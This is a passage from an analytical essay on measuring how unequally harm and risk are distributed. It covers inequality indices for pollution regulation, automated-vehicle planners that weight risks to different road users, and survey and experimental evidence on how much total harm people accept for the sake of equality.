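An absolute measure isn't necessarily consistent. Lambert and Zheng consider measures that average some curved function of each person's distance from the mean. These are consistent only if they treat equal distances above and below the mean alike, as squaring does. A measure that weights people by rank is consistent only if the weights at the two ends are equal and opposite, as they are in the mean pairwise difference. Another theorem is that among measures that split into parts within and between groups,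 only the variance can be consistent when there are three or more people.

Their last theorem shows that no consistent measure based on distances from the mean can count a transfer more when it takes place among the worse off, a property many economists want. The worse off have the highest harms but the lowest safety, so a formula that gives extra weight to high numbers favors the worse off when applied to harm and the better off when applied to safety.

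On a scale from 0 to 8, the harms (7, 3, 3, 3) and (1, 5, 5, 5) are mirror images, because subtracting each number in one from 8 gives the other. Under a consistent measure that uses a single formula, they must be equally unequal. The one-sided standard deviation fails this test because it separates being singled out for harm from being singled out for safety, which is also why someone might prefer it.

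*Consistent Comparisons of Attainment and Shortfall Inequality* (Bosmans 2016) allows separate formulas for harm and for safety. It is reasonable to require that the two formulas rank situations in the same way, but they don't have to be identical. An analyst could count distances above the mean for harm and distances below it for safety, and would always get the same answer. This seems right, so the theorems are no argument against one-sided measures.

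It also means that someone could keep a relative measure of harm by first converting safety scores back into harm. Chakravarty, Chattopadhyay and D'Ambrosio (2015) mention a related criticism in *On a Family of Achievement and Shortfall Inequality Indices*. The theorems define safety by subtraction, and if an analyst defined it by a ratio, absolute measures would fail instead of relative ones. For probabilities, though, there is little choice but to subtract, since the chance of survival is 1 minus the chance of death. The stronger objection to relative measures is that they can show progress towards equality when everyone suffers extra harm.

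### Indices for pollution and health risk

Levy and colleagues wanted a measure that American regulators could report alongside the total health benefits of a pollution rule. They required it to satisfy the transfer principle, and preferred one that can be broken down by group and lets the user choose how much weight to give different parts of the distribution. They chose the Atkinson index, whose parameter ε sets the aversion to inequality, and kept the Gini coefficient to check results. They rejected the squared coefficient of variation in the mistaken belief that it fails the transfer principle at high levels of risk. It satisfies the principle at every level, because a transfer leaves the mean unchanged and always lowers the variance.

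A more serious problem is that the Atkinson index was designed for incomes, where the worst off have the lowest numbers, whereas with risks the lowest numbers belong to the safest people. For harms of (10, 8, 3, 1) and ε = 0.5, moving one unit from the person at 3 to the person at 1 lowers the index about ten times as much as moving one unit from the person at 10 to the person at 8, although the gap is 2 in both cases. If ε is 1 or more and anyone has zero harm, the index takes its maximum value of 1, so it would be 1 for a5, which spares a pedestrian completely, compared with 0.37 for a10.

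This affects the example Levy and colleagues use to demonstrate the index. Ten areas have 100 residents each, and pollution rises from 1 in area 1 to 10 in area 10. The more polluted areas also have more residents who are twice as sensitive to pollution as the others. A regulator can remove 5 units of pollution by halving it in selected areas. Halving it in area 10 prevents the most harm and also reduces inequality the most.

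If that option isn't available, halving pollution in areas 1 and 9 prevents 860 units of harm, and halving it in areas 4 and 6 prevents 710. Levy and colleagues found that choosing among such pairs involved a trade-off between total harm and equality when ε was high. The trade-off arises here because, at an ε of 2, halving pollution in areas 1 and 9 raises the index from 0.56 to 0.65, while halving it in areas 4 and 6 raises it only to 0.58. The larger rise occurs mainly because the residents of area 1, already among the safest, become safer still.

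Sheriff and Maguire correct this by raising harms to a power greater than 1, which puts the extra weight on people at high risk. With a power of 2, the trade-off disappears. The uniform level of risk that would be as bad as the actual distribution falls from 10.85 to 9.85 when the regulator cleans up areas 1 and 9, but only to 10.42 when it cleans up areas 4 and 6.

They also recommend ranking policies by this equal level instead of by an index of inequality, because a more equal distribution can still be worse. For example, the corresponding relative index is lower for a10 than for a5, but a5 ranks better because its equal level is 2.38 and a10's is 3.40.

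Their preferred formula comes from work by Kolm and Robert Pollak. For harms it is

K = (1/a) × ln[(1/n) Σ e^(a × hᵢ)]

where a is a positive number that sets the aversion to inequality. Each harm is first turned into an exponential, so severe harms count disproportionately, and the logarithm then converts the average back into units of harm. At an a of 0.2, A scores 3.85, C scores 4 and B scores 4.05. Adding the same harm to everyone raises K by exactly that amount, and the equal level of risk and the equal level of survival always sum to 1 if the analyst uses the matching formula for survival.

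When a is small, K is close to m + (a/2)V, so it behaves much like a variance penalty with λ = a/2. But levelling down never lowers K, because raising anyone's harm raises the average of the exponentials. Like λ on the variance, a has to change when the unit of harm does. Choosing a is also as much a value judgment as choosing λ, so Sheriff and Maguire repeat their calculations at several values of a.

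They tried the formula on American limits for formaldehyde, a chemical that pressed-wood furniture and building materials give off and that can cause cancer. Concern about poor families in emergency trailers after Hurricane Katrina had helped prompt the law. But levels are highest in new homes with new furniture, so the benefits might have gone mostly to the well-off. The results, in fatal cancers per million people, suggest otherwise:

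| | No new limits | Proposed limits | Stricter alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean risk | 1.217 | 1.183 | 1.081 |
| Standard deviation | 0.845 | 0.779 | 0.592 |
| Equal level of risk (K) | 1.352 | 1.294 | 1.141 |

Under the proposed limits, K fell by 0.073 for people below the poverty line and by 0.055 for people above it. The case shows that regulators could use the formula with data they already have. It provides little evidence about which measure is best, because the mean, the standard deviation and their ratio all fall as the limits become stricter.

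### Who is counted

Every measure of spread needs a list of people, and changing the list can change the result. If two people each bear a harm of 4, the variance is zero. Adding two unharmed bystanders raises it to 4, although nobody's harm has changed. Adding many more has opposite effects on absolute and relative measures:

| Unharmed bystanders | Mean | Variance | Mean pairwise difference | Coefficient of variation |
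|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.67 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 2.56 | 1.42 | 2 |
| 98 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 7 |

Who is counted can also change which action scores better. Suppose two people could either share a danger and bear a harm of 4 each, or leave one of them to bear 6 and the other nothing. With a variance penalty and a λ of 0.15, sharing scores 4 and concentrating the harm scores 4.35, where lower is better. If two bystanders who are safe either way are included, sharing scores 2.6 and concentrating scores 2.51, so concentrating the harm on one person now ranks first. A sum of transformed harms avoids this problem too.

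An obvious policy is to count only the people whom at least one available action would affect. That excludes people on the other side of town, but it lets an action that nobody would choose influence the decision. If a car's planner adds a reckless swerve towards a crowded pavement as an option, everyone on the pavement is counted. For pollution rules, Levy and colleagues suggest measuring inequality over the same area as total health benefits, then checking whether a larger or smaller area would change the ranking. They also recommend using the finest geographical detail available, since a county average can hide large differences within the county.

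Dividing by the number of people makes groups of different sizes comparable, but it doesn't settle who should be counted. Economists often require a measure of inequality to stay the same when a whole population is copied. If four more people join A and bear the same harms of 6, 6, 0 and 0, the variance stays at 9. The mean pairwise difference falls from 4 to 3.43 because it leaves out comparisons of each person with themselves, which are a larger share of all comparisons in a small group. The version that divides by n² stays the same. A designer who wants one λ for scenes of every size may prefer that version, although its limit on λ for avoiding levelling down depends on n.

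### Harm people have already suffered

The choice of a starting point raises a similar problem. Suppose one action gives two people harms of 2 and 2, and another gives them 1 and 4. The first action causes less total harm and divides it equally. But if person 1 has already borne 6 units of harm from earlier decisions, the cumulative harms are (8, 2) under the first action and (7, 4) under the second, with variances of 9 and 2.25. At a λ of 0.1, the first action scores better if the rule includes only new harm, but the second scores better if it includes cumulative harm.

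Sounderpandian (1989), in *Ex Ante Equity in Public Risk*, proposed including past inequity when judging how fairly a decision distributes risk. Levy and colleagues likewise say that analysts should account for people's existing risks, because poor and minority communities may already carry burdens that a study of one pollutant would miss. Analysts using an absolute measure can safely leave out past harm only if everyone has suffered the same amount.

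Levy and colleagues acknowledge that if the measure includes the past, even uniform pollution could count as unequal, because some people were already less healthy. One could reply that pollution policy should make exposure equal and leave other disparities to other policies. But the Clean Air Act requires regulators to protect especially sensitive people, which may mean giving them cleaner air than everyone else. The question arises mainly for public agencies, since a car's planner has no access to people's histories.

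### Whose estimate of the risk

The list of harms also depends on whose information the analyst uses. An overtaking driver may know there is plenty of room, while the driver in front, who can't see the other car in the blind spot, would be alarmed when it cut in. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (February 2026), Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues built a planner that estimates the risk of each possible collision twice, once from the automated car's perspective and once from the other road user's.

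The planner balances progress along its route against one of three risk costs. The egoistic cost averages the risks to the car, the altruistic cost averages the risks to other road users, and the collective cost is the mean of the two. Tolksdorf and colleagues ran 683 simulated scenarios, of which 547 were T-junctions, 71 were merges and 65 came from recordings of an American highway. They repeated each scenario with other road users' uncertainty about what the car would do set to low, moderate and high.

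Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner lowered the risk to other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the risk to the car itself by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic planner had the highest total risk, because it put the car in much more danger without consistently making others safer than the collective planner did. The collective planner drove more assertively when others could predict its movements. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when uncertainty was low and waited for a larger gap when uncertainty was higher.

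Apart from a constant factor, the collective cost is the plain sum of all the risks divided by the number of other road users, so these results don't test a dispersion penalty. The standard deviations that Tolksdorf and colleagues report describe how much total risk varied between scenarios, not how unequally people shared it. The planner also leaves out collisions between other road users, so if the car's braking caused two vehicles behind it to hit each other, neither would count as harmed.

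Dividing by the number of road users also weakens risk relative to progress in a crowded scene, though it doesn't change how the planner ranks two paths by risk alone. A given danger to one cyclist counts a tenth as much when the planner divides by twenty road users as when it divides by two, even if the other nineteen face no risk.

The reductions in risk are also estimates from the same formulas that the planner minimises. The other vehicles followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car, so their uncertainty about it couldn't cause or prevent a collision in the simulation. The researchers set the level of that uncertainty by hand. The experiment does show that the choice of perspective changes how the car drives, but not whether a person's own estimate of risk belongs in hᵢ. That estimate may reflect real danger, since surprised drivers make mistakes, but it may also reflect alarm at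 a safe manoeuvre.

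## What people choose when they distribute harm

Sarin suggested finding the penalty weight λ by asking what equal level of harm would be as bad as a given unequal distribution. Researchers have put similar questions to students, online panels and national samples. Many participants accepted extra harm for the sake of equality, but the amount depended heavily on the task.

### Trading total harm for equality

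Cropper, Krupnick and Raich (2016), in *Preferences for Equality in Environmental Outcomes*, used the procedure closest to Sarin's. They told 913 Americans about a state with two identical regions, where pollution causes cancer or, in one version, lung disease. One clean-up programme would leave the regions with risks of 1 and 9, and another would leave both at 5. If a respondent chose the equal risks, the researchers raised the equal level in steps until the respondent switched. The median respondent switched at about 7.5, accepting a 50% rise in average risk for equality. The median was the same when respondents imagined living in the state without knowing which region they would be in.

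However, 29% of respondents kept choosing the equal programme even when it left both regions at 9. That choice breaches the Pareto principle, because it makes one region much worse off and helps nobody. Cropper and colleagues report that the average respondent would accept a 22% rise, but that average leaves out the 29%, whose answers set only a lower limit on the rise they would accept. Counting them at that limit raises the average to about 39%.

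Some respondents may have misread the task. Only 32% answered all four comprehension questions correctly at the first attempt. Most of those who made one mistake didn't realise that the region to be cleaned up would be chosen at random. Some respondents assumed it would be the richer region, so for them choosing equal risks was also a way to avoid favouring the rich.

Hsu, Anen and Quartz (2008), in *The Right and the Good*, used real losses. They set aside money for 24 meals for each of a group of children at a Ugandan orphanage, and 26 volunteers in a brain scanner decided which children would lose meals. In each of 18 trials, either one child would lose between 15 and 23 meals, or two other children would together lose at least as many. The volunteers had 3.5 seconds to pull a lever that switched the loss between the one child and the other two.

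The researchers fitted a rule to the choices that adds the total number of meals lost to a weight times the Gini coefficient of the losses. The best-fitting weight was 6.95. Splitting one child's loss evenly between two lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.67 to 0.33, so under this rule an even split is better if it adds fewer than about 2.3 lost meals to the total. When the choice was between taking 23 meals from one child and 13 from each of two, 46% chose the split, compared with 38% when the two children would lose 21 and 5.

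The University of Illinois News Bureau's press release *Justice in the brain* reports Hsu as saying that the volunteers "overwhelmingly" chose equity. But the fitted rule favours splitting the loss in only nine of the 18 trials, and in six of those nine the split takes away no extra meals.

The strongest preference for equality comes from Spain. Abásolo and Tsuchiya (2004), in *Exploring social welfare functions and violation of monotonicity*, analysed interviews with 973 people about two social classes, with life expectancies of 75 and 70 years. One health programme would add two years for each class, and the other would add years only for the lower class. 57% of people preferred the second programme even when it gave the lower class no more than the first did, which meant that the higher class missed out on two years and nobody gained.

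Critics pointed out that the interviewers hadn't let people call the programmes equally good, and that a series of small steps might lead people to put off switching. In *Is more health always better?*, Abásolo and Tsuchiya (2009) ran a retest that allowed ties on the first question and added a harder choice. The second programme now gave the lower class only 1.5 years and the higher class nothing, so both classes did worse than with two years each. Of 327 people, 165 still chose the second programme. Another group answered the questions in random order, with similar results.

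The mean pairwise difference allows a rough comparison of these studies, because its λ doesn't depend on the unit of harm. In the table, each region or social class counts as one person.

| Study | Trade-off | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | 2.3 extra meals lost to split one child's loss between two | 0.11 to 0.18 |
| Cropper and colleagues, median | Average risk rises by 2.5 to close a gap of 8 | 0.31 |
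| Abásolo and Tsuchiya, median in the retest | Average gain falls by 1.25 years to narrow a gap by 1.5 years | Above 0.83 |

A λ above a half can favour levelling down. The median Spanish respondent was well above that limit, and the median American was within it. The Spanish figure probably also reflects sympathy for the poor. In another part of the retest, 100 rich people and 100 poor people started with the same life expectancy. Respondents preferred a gain of one year for each group to two years for the rich alone by 80% to 13%, but they preferred it to two years for the poor alone by only 53% to 43%. A dispersion penalty that treats people as interchangeable can't represent that difference. The children in the orphanage experiment were alike in most respects, which may be one reason its λ is so much lower.

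### Chances, results and catastrophe

In *An experimental investigation of social risk preferences for health*, Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2023) tested whether people want equal chances or equal results, which none of the tasks above did. Their participants, 146 students and recent graduates in Rotterdam, imagined two groups of people who would live for 40 years unless something shortened their lives, typically by ten years. In one task, they chose between a certain loss for one group and a coin toss to decide which group would bear it. The toss was favoured by 84% of participants in most of their answers.

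Equal chances had broad support, but participants split almost evenly when they chose between the toss and a shared fate, in which either both groups would lose years or neither would. In that choice, 52% mostly favoured the toss, although the shared fate comes first in the ranking that Fleurbaey called intuitive. Aversion to unequal chances was unrelated to aversion to risk, which suggests that a single curve applied to each person's harm can't describe both attitudes.

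An earlier survey of American students by Keller and Sarin (1988) found more support for everyone sharing the same fate. As Attema and colleagues describe it, the students considered miners trapped in two places. Rescuers could save the miners in one place, chosen at random, or attempt both rescues with a 50% chance of losing everyone. Most students chose to attempt both. Attema and colleagues report the opposite pattern for health in Spain, citing a 2020 study by Abásolo and Tsuchiya in which people minded risk to the whole population more than unequal results.

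In the miners' case, the group faces a riskier prospect in exchange for more equal results. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in a reply to Keeney also titled *Equity and Public Risk*, examined a different choice, between the certain death of one unidentified person out of N and an independent 1/N risk of death for each person. When N is large, the independent risks carry about a 37% chance of no deaths, 37% of one and 26% of two or more. Keeney had proved that a preference for equal risks conflicts with aversion to catastrophe, and a majority of respondents showed the aversion to catastrophe.

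If the unidentified victim could be anyone, each person's risk is 1/N under both options, so the choice tests only how people feel about the number of deaths. The result therefore doesn't show that people care little about equal chances. It bears on equality only if, as in Keeney's model, society ranks risks by the death toll alone.

People can also agree about fairness without agreeing about what to do. *Chinese and Americans agree on what is fair* (Bian and Keller, 1999) compared Chinese students' and junior professionals' answers about risky decisions with those of the Americans in Keller and Sarin's study. The two groups judged fairness similarly, but only the Americans' choices were consistent with their judgments. Asking people only which option is fairer therefore can't reveal λ, which depends on how much weight they give to fairness when it conflicts with other goals.

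People's choices also depend on when they are asked. *When Fair Isn't Fair* found in an experiment with lottery tickets that many participants first chose an allocation that gave people fair chances, then asked the experimenters to divide the tickets evenly again if one of them won. The tickets offered benefits rather than harms, but the pattern matches the worry that equal chances stop satisfying people once they know the result.

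### Spreading a fixed amount of risk

Suppose exactly one person in a hundred must suffer a harm. Every measure of spread in expected harms favours a lottery that gives each person a 1% chance. In *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes* (2021), Heidari, Barocas and colleagues argue that people may prefer to confine the risk to a small group. They present a mathematical model but did not test it on participants.

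The model relies on a common finding in psychology, that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. It replaces each probability p with a weight w(p) and adds up the weights. One well-known curve with this shape, proposed by the economist Drazen Prelec, is

w(p) = exp[−(−ln p)^0.65]

where 0.65 is an illustrative value. A certain victim then counts as 1 unit of perceived harm, a coin toss between two people as 0.91, a draw among three as 1.04 and a lottery among all hundred as 6.7. The coin toss scores best because it avoids a certain victim without making many people worry.

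Heidari and colleagues compare this with the American military draft. From 18 until they turned 26, men used to be uncertain whether they would be called up. A later system put men in the top priority group for the year they were 20 and gave them lower priority each year after that, which concentrated the risk on fewer people at a time. The example fits the model, but it isn't clear evidence that people prefer unequal risks. Each man would pass through the top group at the same age, so lifetime chances could stay roughly equal even though chances in a given year were unequal.

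In Keller and Sarin's survey, most students preferred to spread a 10% risk of death over ten rescuers instead of letting one die for certain. With this curve, the model predicts the opposite choice, because ten risks of 10% count as 1.8 units of perceived harm and the certain death counts as 1.

### Choices about driving

In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) asked people in Germany to position a self-driving car between two other road users. Participants could move the car left or right in 99 steps. The middle position minimised the chance of a collision, and moving towards one side made a collision there more likely. Any collision would kill everyone involved. Of 4,104 people, 1,807 answered both comprehension questions correctly, and each of them judged one situation.

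On average, participants placed the car closer to the vehicle with fewer people in it. When the self-driving car was empty, changing the numbers from equal to five people on one side and one on the other moved the average position by about nine steps. The middle position would have given all six people the same risk, so participants were willing to put one person at higher risk than the others to reduce the expected number of deaths.

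That is evidence against putting equality before everything else, but it doesn't rule out a moderate penalty on spread. Krügel and Uhl compared the chosen positions with the middle of the lane, not with the position that would minimise expected deaths. If participants didn't move all the way to that position, the reason could be concern for the lone driver or reluctance to drive off-centre.

Participants who imagined riding in the self-driving car moved it almost as far, although this raised their own risk. Krügel and Uhl conclude that people are more altruistic about small risks than about unavoidable accidents. The danger was imaginary, however, so participants risked nothing by being generous.

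In the survey behind the Munich planner's weights, Geisslinger tried to measure preferences about spread directly by showing respondents nine pairs of options, each with risks to two people. In one question, option A gives the first person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the second safe. Option B gives the first person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20% chance of a harm of 1.

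| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Average expected harm | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Gap in expected harm | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Worst possible harm | 0.6 | 1 |

Because the averages are equal, choosing A implies that a person gives more weight to the worst case than to equality, and choosing B implies the reverse. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights. Geisslinger found the combination that best fitted each person's nine answers and averaged the results over 247 participants. These averages became the planner's weights, including the low weight of 0.12 on equality.

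The three terms describe most participants' choices well. Some combination of them fitted all nine answers for 81% of participants, but would fit random answers only about 7% of the time. However, 80% of the participants were men, most were in their twenties or thirties, and Germans were heavily overrepresented. The low weight on equality also depends on the separate worst-case term, since people who want to protect a victim can express that through either that term or the equality one. A survey that offered only average risk and equality might have produced a higher λ.

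### Absolute or squared gaps

With two people, the standard deviation, the mean absolute deviation and the mean pairwise difference are all fixed multiples of the gap between the two people's harms. Geisslinger's survey therefore can't show which of these measures fits people's judgments best, and neither can any other task with two people or two equal groups treated as units. Only the variance differs, because it is proportional to the square of that gap.

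In an indirect test of the variance penalty, Cropper and colleagues divided all the risks in their survey by 1,000 for 160 respondents. If people applied a variance penalty with a fixed λ, the penalty would shrink a thousand times more than the mean, and they would accept hardly any extra risk for equality. The median respondent still accepted a rise of about 30%, compared with 50% in the basic version, which suggests that people respond to gaps in proportion to the size of the risks. However, focus groups indicated that few people thought about the absolute size of the risks at all, so the result may reflect inattention more than a considered view.

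Behavioural economists have studied the form of inequality aversion mostly through experiments with money. In 1999, Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model in which people dislike gaps between themselves and each other person. For harms, the cost to person i would be

hᵢ + α × (average gap to people with less harm) + β × (average gap to people with more harm)

where each average divides by all n − 1 other people and counts a gap in the wrong direction as zero. The number α measures how much people mind being worse off than others, and β how much they mind being better off. Averaging this cost over everyone gives

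m + [(α + β)/2] × P

because each pair's gap enters once with weight α and once with weight β. The model therefore leads to the mean pairwise difference P, with λ equal to the average of α and β. If the two numbers add up to more than 1, λ exceeds a half and the combined rule can favour levelling down.

Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels proposed a rival model in 2000, in which people care about their own payoff and their share of the total. For a given payoff, they like their share best when it is 1/n. A common version penalizes the squared distance from that share. If we apply this penalty to harms and average it over everyone, it is proportional to V/m², the square of the coefficient of variation. Because this measure is relative to the mean, the sum of the mean and the penalty can fall when everyone's harm rises.

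The models also differ on who would object to the inequality. Under action B, person 2 bears exactly the average harm, so they would have no objection in the Bolton-Ockenfels model. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, they would object to the gap between their harm and that of each of the other three people.

Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel compared the models in 2004 by asking people to divide money among others. The Fehr-Schmidt model predicted choices better than the other model, but apparently because it often agreed with maximin, the rule of doing the most for whoever is worst off. A combination of selfishness, concern for the total and maximin explained most of the choices, including important patterns that neither model could explain.

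*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) illustrates why such tests are hard to interpret. Online participants chose among health proposals that would benefit three equal groups, in cases where the sum and the product of the benefits favoured different proposals. One case included benefits of (1, 101, 101), which have the larger sum, and (51, 51, 51), which have the larger product. Participants strongly preferred the options with the larger product.

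Choosing (51, 51, 51) is consistent with both giving priority to the worst off and valuing equality. Maximising a product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms, which fits a prioritarian rule that transforms each person's benefit before adding. In this case, subtracting λ times the mean pairwise difference from the average benefit also favours (51, 51, 51) once λ exceeds 0.25.

Findings about money may not apply to harm. Cropper and colleagues also asked their respondents about taking $1,000 from each household in the top 40% by income to help those in the bottom 40%. They estimate that the average respondent would give up 5% of average income for complete equality, well below the 22% rise in risk. The comparison is rough because the initial inequality in income differed from that in risk. Views about income also depended strongly on politics. Among people who called themselves extremely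 liberal, 88% accepted the transfer when none of the money was lost, compared with 16% of those who called themselves extremely conservative.

### From choices to a moral rule

The choices that breach the Pareto principle bear most on the dispute between egalitarians and prioritarians. Half of the Spanish respondents chose a programme that was worse for both classes, which a large dispersion penalty can explain but a sum of transformed harms can't. Some of them may have misunderstood the task or been hostile to the rich, so their answers don't prove that people value equality for its own sake.

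The survey answers weaken the levelling-down objection to equality, since a philosopher who relies on the intuition behind it can't assume that nearly everyone shares it. But they don't refute the objection, because respondents did not have to consider it or defend their choices against it. Researchers could test whether people keep the preference after reflection by pointing out that the option they chose is worse for everyone and letting them reconsider.

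Researchers who combine total health and equality in one formula have usually assumed that an extra unit matters less the more someone already has. *A universal preference for equality in health?* notes that this assumption was borrowed from the study of income, and that surveys about health have produced answers that seem incompatible with it. A formula that fit those answers better would describe the respondents more accurately, but whether a health service should follow it is a moral question.

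A public agency might still want its λ to reflect citizens' views, since they bear the risks and pay for the protection. It would then have to decide how to treat answers that breach the Pareto principle. Suppose it caps every λ at just under a half. The American median stays at 0.31 because it is below the cap. The Spanish median falls from above 0.83 to the cap, so the agency's own moral judgment would determine the weight in the Spanish case.
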